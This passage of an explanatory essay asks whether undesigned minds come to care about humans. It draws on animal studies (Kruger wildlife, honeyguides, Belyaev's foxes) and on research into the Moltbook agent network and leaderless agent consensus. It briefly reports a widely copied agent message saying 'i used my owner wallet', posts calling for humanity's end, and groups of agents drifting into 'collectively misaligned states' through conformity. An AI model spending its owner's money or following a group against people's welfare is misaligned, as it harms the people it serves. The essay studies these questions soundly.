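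Elephants ran more often when they heard lions than when they heard people. Several times, on hearing lions, they ran towards the loudspeaker and attacked it. They never did this when they heard people, but they left the water sooner. Adult elephants can drive off lions, but not people with guns.

The rule that explains tame lizards can also explain this fear. Suppose leaving the water early lowers an impala's chance of survival by one in 10,000. The impala should still leave whenever it hears people if staying would kill it more than one time in 10,000. So it can be right to flee even if nearly everyone it hears is a tourist.

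*Ungulates’ Behavioral Responses to Humans as an Apex Predator* cautions that animals may react to disturbance in general rather than to humans as predators. The equal volume and the control sounds largely rule this out for the Kruger animals. However, the birds were common local species, so their calls may have been more familiar than human voices beside a waterhole at night. Unfamiliarity alone would not explain why voices caused more alarm than gunshots.

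Experiments elsewhere give similar results. *Fear of the human ‘super predator’ in native marsupials and introduced deer* summarises experiments in which animals were typically 2.1 times as likely to flee, or to flee faster, when they heard humans as when they heard leopards, cougars, bears, dogs or wolves. The figures ranged from 1.4 to 5.0.

These animals pay close attention to humans because humans can kill them, but nothing in the experiments suggests that they care what happens to people.

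### A bird that recruits people

The greater honeyguide, an African bird, eats beeswax. It is good at finding wild bees' nests but cannot easily open them, because they are often deep inside trees and the bees sting. People can subdue the bees with smoke and cut the nest open. So the bird, without any training, calls to people and flies from tree to tree towards a nest, where they take the honey and it eats the wax they leave.

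The Yao people of northern Mozambique call honeyguides with a loud trill followed by a grunt. In *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism* (2016), Claire Spottiswoode, Keith Begg and Colleen Begg tested whether the call works. On experimental honey hunts, they played recordings of the call, of honey-hunters shouting arbitrary words, or of another bird (University of Cambridge, *How honeyguide birds talk to people*, 2016).

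With the control sounds, a honeyguide guided the hunters about 33% of the time and led them to a nest on 17% of hunts. With the Yao call, these figures rose to 66% and 54%. This means that once a bird had started guiding, the hunters found a nest about 52% of the time with the control sounds and 82% with the call. So the call seems to have made birds more likely to start guiding and, once they had started, to lead the hunters to a nest.

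Spottiswoode and the anthropologist Brian Wood later compared the Yao call with the melodic whistle that Hadza honey-hunters use in Tanzania. The University of Cambridge's *Successful honey-hunters know how to communicate with wild birds* reports that Tanzanian honeyguides were over three times as likely to cooperate when they heard the Hadza whistle as when they heard the Yao call. In Mozambique, honeyguides were almost twice as likely to cooperate when they heard the Yao call. *Culturally-determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides* reports that the two calls carried equally well, which suggests that the birds learn what local people sound like.

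Honeyguides pay attention to people because they benefit from cooperating with them. They depend on people for some of their food and can tell a useful partner from a useless one. Spottiswoode (2017), in *One good turn*, writes that honeyguides "use humans" to get wax. They are not gentle in general, as a honeyguide lays its eggs in other birds' nests, and its chick kills its foster siblings soon after they hatch.

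Yao hunters reward honeyguides with wax, and many believe that a bird that gets none will later lead people to a dangerous animal. *To Bees or Not to Bees* confirms that honeyguides sometimes lead people to animals other than bees, but concludes that this is probably not a punishment. It doesn't look like concern either, since a bird that cared about its partners and understood the danger would try not to lead them to a snake.

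Living near people does not by itself produce such a partnership. *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* counts 17 species of honeyguide in Africa, of which only this one definitely cooperates with humans. The partnership has disappeared from many parts of Africa. It is still common in Eswatini, but mainly as a pastime for boys who herd cattle, according to *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* (Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 83 honey-hunters and beekeepers. The birds still want wax, but fewer people now need the honey, so either side can end the partnership.

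### Foxes that people bred to be friendly

In 1959 the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment to find out how wild animals become domesticated. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, it started with 30 male and 100 female foxes from fur farms. The experimenters bred only foxes that acted friendly towards a person, for example by whining and wagging their tails. They bred about 5% of the males and 20% of the females in each generation.

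Most of the first foxes were fearful, aggressive or both when a person reached towards them. *Human Social Evolution* reports that, several generations later, the foxes sought contact with people. They also had lower levels of stress hormones, and many had floppy ears and curly tails.

A standard formula in animal breeding shows why such a change can be so quick:

R = h²S,

where S is how far the chosen parents are above the average, h² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit, and R is how far the next generation moves. If tameness follows a bell curve, the tamest 5% of males are on average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, and the tamest 20% of females 1.40. The average of the two is 1.73. If foxes inherit a third of the variation, each generation gains about 0.58 standard deviations. After four generations, the average fox would be as tame as the tamest 1% of the founders.

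But the founders came from farmed stock. *Fear and Foxes* reports that DNA traced their ancestry to Canada, where farmers on Prince Edward Island had kept foxes that had beautiful fur and could breed in captivity. *Being a Dog* states that farmers had already selected this stock for docility over more than 50 generations. Even at a tenth of the rate calculated above, 50 generations would have moved the foxes 2.9 standard deviations, more than Belyaev's first four generations would have added. The experiment therefore shows that selection can make farmed foxes seek out people, but not how quickly it could do so in wild ones.

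Of these cases, only the tame foxes show an attitude to humans that resembles concern. A fox that wags its tail at a visitor seems to like company. However, *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* notes that researchers usually define tameness as reduced fear or aggression. An animal could show neither fear nor aggression and still not care whether people were well or ill. Enjoying someone's company also isn't quite the same as caring how they fare. Foxes could be tested for concern in the same way as digital soups, by checking whether helping continues when it brings the helper no benefit.

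Individual animals can also learn to pay attention to humans and understand them within their lifetimes, without being bred for it. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* reports that some dolphins and seals seem to grasp that a human gesture is meant to tell them something. Most of these animals had spent years in close contact with humans, often in research or shows.

### Whether indifference is the default

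| Animals | Attention to humans | Stake in humans | Concern for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island lizards | They run late, but they do run | Small, until people hunt them or bring in predators | No sign |
| Mammals around Kruger | They distinguish human voices from other dangers | People can kill them | No sign |
| Greater honeyguides | They learn the local call | People open nests for them | No sign |
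| Farm foxes | They seek contact | People feed them and decide which may breed | Possible, but these studies did not test for it |

These results roughly fit the idea that animals ignore humans until humans affect their survival. Selection should produce the same behaviour in programs that people can copy or delete. But the idea needs some corrections.

A species can die out before it evolves to pay attention to humans, even when humans affect its survival. *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* cites an estimate that 95% of the bird and mammal extinctions since 1500 happened on islands, largely because island animals were so vulnerable to hunters and introduced predators. A population can only evolve a response if some of its members already respond a little and survive long enough to breed.

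Animals' attention can also outlast the reason for it. Cooper and colleagues mention deer that may have kept their response to a species of wild cat for thousands of years after it disappeared. But a lizard population that people moved to an island with fewer predators became tamer within 30 years. Because these cases differ so much, they don't show how long machines would keep responding to people they no longer needed.

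Contact with humans changed how closely the lizards, the Kruger mammals and the honeyguides attended to them, but these animals showed no concern for people. Only the foxes, whose breeders selected them for friendliness, developed anything that might be concern.

Unlike the microbes of early life, these animals have minds, so their apparent lack of concern is some evidence that undesigned minds are usually indifferent to humans. The evidence is weak because the researchers measured running, guiding and tameness, not concern. Most of the animals also probably cannot understand what is good for a human, whereas a highly intelligent machine could.

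### How far animals resemble machines

It would be a mistake to count the species in the table and treat the result as the probability that a machine would care about humans. Animals are not a random sample of undesigned minds, because they all share ancestors with humans, and the ones in these studies have bodies that can be hurt, as ours can. The species are not a random sample of animals either. Biologists study honeyguides because their behaviour is so unusual, and the Kruger cameras recorded only animals that came to drink where people hunt.

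Other mammals may be more likely than a machine to care about humans because they resemble humans more. Fox cubs depend on their mothers and are friendly to them, and adult domestic animals often keep some of the behaviour of the young. Belyaev's selection may have worked so quickly partly because it could extend foxes' existing bond with their mothers to humans. Programs in a digital soup have no parents that feed them and no young to look after, so even if people copied only the friendliest programs, they would have no such bond to extend.

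## What groups of AI agents do when no one organises them

Language-model agents start with more information about humans than any fox or honeyguide could collect, because companies train the underlying models on enormous amounts of human writing. Any interest that groups of these agents show in humans could come from that writing, from the instructions people give them, or from the way the groups organise themselves. Only interest that came from the groups' self-organisation would be strong evidence about a machine intelligence that nobody designed.

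### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. It works like Reddit, except that only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote, while people watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model operate programs on its owner's computer and prompts it at regular intervals. Within days, agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion based on crustaceans and declaring humanity obsolete.

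*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers Moltbook's first three and a half days, in which 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. The phrase "my human", which agents use for their owners, appeared 12,026 times, and Holtz inferred that about 9.4% of messages contained it. Agents were not always affectionate about their owners; Fortune (2026) mentions a bot that complained about its human.

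Holtz also found that 37.6% of the distinct messages contained at least one word connected with human relations. But his list includes "user", "friend" and "master", so the figure would include a message about a user account, or one in which an agent greeted another as a friend.

The agents hardly talked to one another. No one answered 93.5% of the comments, and when one agent had replied to another, the other had replied to it at some point about 20% of the time. Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of all messages, and seven texts accounted for 16.1%. Two of those seven advertised the same cryptocurrency. Holtz warns that a few copied texts may distort some of his totals, so the 12,026 uses of "my human" can't all be treated as separate signs of interest in a human.

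*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts about 106,000 English-language posts by title into six themes, including helping humans. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger analysis, covering 47,379 agents over 23 days. Subjects about people, or relations between people and AI, made up 16.7% of the topics in posts and about 16% of the posts. Subjects about the agents' own nature and experiences made up 10.4% of the topics but 21.3% of the posts. The agents therefore wrote disproportionately about themselves, but not about people. This fits Schmidhuber's prediction that AIs would mostly be interested in AIs, but it has a simpler explanation.

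### Where "my human" comes from

An owner enters an agent on Moltbook by sending it a line telling it to read the site's instruction file, as the programmer Simon Willison showed on his blog. A copy of the file on Playbooks tells agents they have to "get claimed by their human" and should send "your human" a link. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the file also suggested topics for posts, including "share something you helped your human with today". The agents had therefore read "your human" before they wrote their first post, though Holtz thought the phrase "my human" seemed to have emerged as a cultural norm among them.

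The suggested topic cannot account for every use of the phrase. Li found that only 755 of 226,938 posts (0.33%) matched the suggestion about helping one's human, and the phrase was far more common. The instructions probably gave the agents a word for their owners, which they then used in posts about other things.

Dube and colleagues examined the text an OpenClaw agent works from when it writes. Each time the software activates the agent, it assembles a long text for the model to continue, containing general instructions, tool descriptions, and files on the agent's identity, user and memories. The software also fetches Moltbook's current advice, such as to "upvote generously". In the agent they inspected, all this came to about 25,300 tokens (words or pieces of words). A typical post that the agent might answer adds about 200 tokens, less than 0.8% of the total. Afterwards the agent keeps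 nothing it read on the site unless it writes a note to itself.

The identity file contains lines such as "You're becoming someone" and a statement that the agent wakes up fresh each session. Dube and colleagues argue that a model given such a file will predictably write about identity and memory, and that most of what looked like a spontaneous culture on Moltbook reflects these files.

This is plausible but not yet proven. The researchers inspected one agent's files in detail but did not test the effect of changing them. A text's share of the tokens also doesn't measure its influence, since a one-line question at the end of a long manual can determine the whole answer. They propose shortening the identity file, or changing it between sessions, to test whether agents then write less about themselves. Someone could test the phrase "my human" in the same way by replacing "human" with "operator"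 throughout the instructions.

An analyst working with Dube and colleagues also read 300 posts and classified 57 as expressing care or concern. But an agent can write warmly about its owner without doing anything for that person. All these studies measure what agents write. Testing for concern would require observing whether an agent helps someone when doing so requires a sacrifice.

### How much people wrote themselves

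Some of the posts may not have come from agents acting on their own. Li tried to identify these by their timing. An OpenClaw agent wakes on a schedule, typically every four hours or more on Moltbook, whereas a person can tell it to post at any moment. For each author Li calculated

CoV = σ / μ,

where μ is the average time between posts and σ is the standard deviation of those times. An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a CoV of zero. One that waits one hour, one hour, one hour and then 13 hours has the same average but a CoV above 1.

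Li treated authors with a coefficient of variation below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by humans. Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure and 54.8% were influenced by humans, with the rest in between. The other 82% of all authors had posted too rarely to classify.

Li's measure probably misses many autonomous agents. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours, decides whether it has anything to post, and posts with probability p. Its CoV is then √(1 − p). If it posts half the time, its CoV is about 0.71, which is too high for the measure to classify it as autonomous. It would have to post more than three quarters of the time to qualify.

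Interruptions have a bigger effect. A security breach took Moltbook offline for about two days at the end of January. An agent with 20 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 48 hours has a CoV of more than 1.5. If the calculation includes the shutdown, a perfectly regular agent could therefore appear to be directed by a human.

Li uses the shutdown to check the measure, because every agent's owner had to log it in again afterwards. But Li describes the result in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In one passage, Li says the agents with human operators came back first, since 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. In another, Li takes the high share of agents with regular timing over the next few days to show that scheduled agents resumed before their operators did.

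Posts calling for an end to humanity were rare. Li found that they fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards, and concluded that people had been promoting them. One group of 118 identical posts combined the words "No more humans" with an offer to trade votes, which looks more like spam than hatred. The phrase "my human" also became less common, falling from 17.2% to 4.4%. Li attributes this to a temporary disruption of the site's suggestions. Another possible explanation is that different agents came back, since advertising increased after the restart and casual social posts fell by about 60%.

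Other evidence points to human involvement. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe. People may have been prompting their agents during those hours, or the agents may run on computers that people switch off at night. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have, and journalists found that outsiders could post as any agent.

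*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) concludes that nobody can determine from the public record how much of the activity on Moltbook was human prompting and how much was the agents' own doing. This seems right, so Moltbook is poor evidence either that agents left to themselves take an interest in humans or that they turn against them.

### Agreement without a leader

Agents that rarely answer one another may not have organised themselves at all. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia used a much simpler setting to test whether agents can organise themselves (*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026).

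Each agent starts with one of two meaningless options, chosen at random. The computer then picks one agent, shows it a list of all the others' current choices, and asks it to choose again. It repeats this until each agent has had about ten turns. According to ScienceAlert, the agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree or to follow the majority. In groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, while those running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

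De Marzo and colleagues describe an agent's choice with a formula that physicists use for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to line up. If N₊ of the N agents favour option A and N₋ favour option B, the group's average opinion is m = (N₊ − N₋)/N. The probability that an agent chooses A is then approximately

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number β is the "majority force". If β is zero, agents ignore one another and choose at random. The larger it is, the more strongly they follow the majority.

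Suppose 30 of 50 agents favour A, so m is 0.2. If β is 1, the next agent chooses A with a probability of about 60%, which is A's present share, so the majority doesn't grow. If β is 3, the probability is 77%, so the majority tends to grow. A lasting majority can therefore form only if β is greater than 1.

Complete agreement requires more. Even when everyone favours A, each agent still has a chance of about e^(−2β) of choosing B on its turn. In a group of N agents, such lapses stay below about one per round only if

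β > ½ ln N.

For a group of 50 agents to agree, β has to exceed about 2.0, and for 1,000 agents, about 3.5. In most of the models, β also falls as the group grows, so the largest group that can agree is the one at which β has fallen to the required value.

| Model behind the agents | Approximate largest group that can agree |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | more than 1,000, the largest group tested |

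The experimenters started with 150 Llama agents and split any group that failed to agree. This produced smaller groups that did agree, including one of 25. More capable models could generally agree in larger groups. All the models named here date from 2024 or earlier, so these limits probably do not hold for current agents.

AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release about the study, compares the limits with the 150 to 200 relationships a person can supposedly maintain. But picking the same letter, which is all a thousand agents had to do, requires much less knowledge of one another than friendship does.

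The limit may have more to do with perception than with social ability. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeats the measurements and argues that agents have trouble noticing a narrow majority in a long list. When three quarters of the group agreed, agents followed the majority perfectly at every group size. De Marzo and colleagues, however, found that the models did about equally well on simple counting tasks whatever the length of the list. Both findings could be correct, because a model that can count may not do so unless asked. If perception is the problem, showing agents the totals instead of the list might allow much larger groups to agree.

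### When a group agrees on the wrong thing

These experiments involved no humans, and neither option was better for anyone. They show that agents can settle on a common choice without a leader, but not what the agents would choose if people's welfare depended on it.

The formula suggests that conformity could hide whatever concern individual agents had for people. Suppose option A is better for people and each agent leans slightly towards it. Physicists would represent this lean by adding a small number h inside the formula, which becomes ½[tanh(βm + h) + 1]. If h is 0.3, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A about 65% of the time. But if β is 3 and three quarters of the others have chosen B, it chooses A only about 8% of the time. A group whose members all leaned slightly towards A could therefore settle on B, the worse option for people, just because B happened to get ahead early.

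De Marzo told ScienceAlert that his team has since found a similar effect, in which groups of agents that each behave well alone can settle into "collectively misaligned states purely through conformity". Removing the cause does not necessarily return the group to its earlier state. This supports the warning that a network of programs could be indifferent to people even if the individual programs were not. The reverse should also be possible, since agents that hardly care about people could conform to a majority that happened to treat people well.

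### What models inherit from human text

Carlsmith has pointed out that training on human writing makes human-like concepts available to a model's motives. A program from a digital soup could not want people to be free, because it has no way to represent people or freedom. A language model has learned to use both concepts, along with others such as promises, pain and consent. If training or experience gives the model goals, those goals can be about these things.

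A language model already has short labels for human welfare, which considerably weakens the argument that concern for humans is improbable because it is complicated to specify.

But the same concepts are just as useful for harming people. A swindler, for example, needs a good understanding of trust. One of the most copied messages on Moltbook, which Holtz found 1,521 times, invited other agents to make money and included the words "i used my owner wallet". Whoever or whatever wrote it had the concept of an owner and applied it to the owner's money. A machine with a concept of humans can pay attention to them and recognise its stake in them. It could also come to care about them, but having the concept doesn't mean that it does.

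Besides separate concepts, models learn how caring people behave, because they learn to continue human writing, which is full of people who comfort friends, apologise and give up something for a stranger. They also learn how cruel people behave, but as Christiano pointed out, developers reward them for treating users well.

The same training also produces caring language that may have no concern behind it. One Moltbook agent wrote that its memory "dies every session unless I beg the filesystem to remember". Dube and colleagues attribute this to an identity file stating that the agent forgets, and to the model's training on human writing about loss and death. They do not treat it as evidence of suffering. An agent's expressions of affection for "my human" could arise in the same way, from an instruction that mentions a human and training on many affectionate sentences. This doesn't prove that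 the agent has no concern, but it makes the agent's words weak evidence of concern.

The inheritance might also wear off as agents learn more from other agents than from people. Brach and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this, although they were mainly interested in the quality of future training data. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 232,000 Moltbook posts and another on the same amount of text written by people on Reddit. They then tested whether each copy repeated common falsehoods, and had a third model rate how well its answers matched human values.

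| Model | Truthfulness score, out of 100 | Rating for values, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 36.6 | 93.1 |
| After heavy training on Moltbook | 18.7 | 92.5 |
| After heavy training on Reddit | 21.4 | 86.9 |

Both kinds of text made the model less truthful by about the same amount, and the agents' writing did not lower its rating for values more than people's writing did. The ratings varied a good deal with lighter training, so the difference in the last column may be due to chance. These results don't suggest that one round of learning from agents removes what a model has absorbed from people. But the Moltbook agents had learned from human text, and humans probably wrote some of their posts. A better test would run a hundred rounds, each using only what the previous generation of agents had written.

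### An experiment that would separate the sources

To find out where agents' interest in humans comes from, experimenters would need to compare groups that differ in only one respect at a time. They could train some models on human text and others on records of a simulated world in which only programs act. They could then give all the models the same tasks, but mention humans in the instructions for only half of each kind.

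| Training | Instructions | What an interest in humans would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | Mention humans | Nothing definite, since either source could explain it |
| Human text | Do not mention humans | Human text is enough to produce it |
| No human text | Mention humans | Instructions are enough to produce it |
| No human text | Do not mention humans | It can arise from the agents' own experience |

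Moltbook fits the top row. The claim that a self-organised intelligence would be indifferent to humans is about the bottom row, where nobody has given the agents a description of people or a reason to care about them.

Agents without human text would still have to meet people. Otherwise, their lack of interest would be as uninformative as that of programs in a sealed simulation. A person could enter the simulated world, control some of its energy, and want things that the agents could discover by watching. The experimenters should also send in an equally complicated program that controlled the same amount of energy. If the agents treated both visitors alike, they would be interested in powerful neighbours in general, not humans in particular.

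The experimenters could then test for attention and concern much as in a digital soup. They could check whether agents predicted what the person would do, and whether they kept helping when it left them worse off and gained them nothing. To see whether dependence on the person mattered, they could let the person control the energy supply of some groups and make the rest self-sufficient. A failure to help would suggest a lack of concern only if the agents could tell what the person wanted, so the experimenters should first check whether the agents predicted the person's wishes accurately.

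They would also need many groups. If agents follow the majority as strongly as some of De Marzo's did, 1,000 agents that all help the person may just be copying a choice a few of them made early on. Such a group counts as one observation, so 20 groups of 50 would be far more informative than one group of 1,000.

Experimenters could run the top half of the table now with existing models, mainly by removing every mention of humans from the instructions and identity files. The bottom half is much harder. Deleting the passages about people from ordinary text would not be enough, because even a manual on bridges is full of human purposes. Models trained only on a simulated world would probably also be less capable, so they might fail to help because they could not plan, not because they were indifferent. A fair comparison would need models trained on human text that were equally poor at planning.
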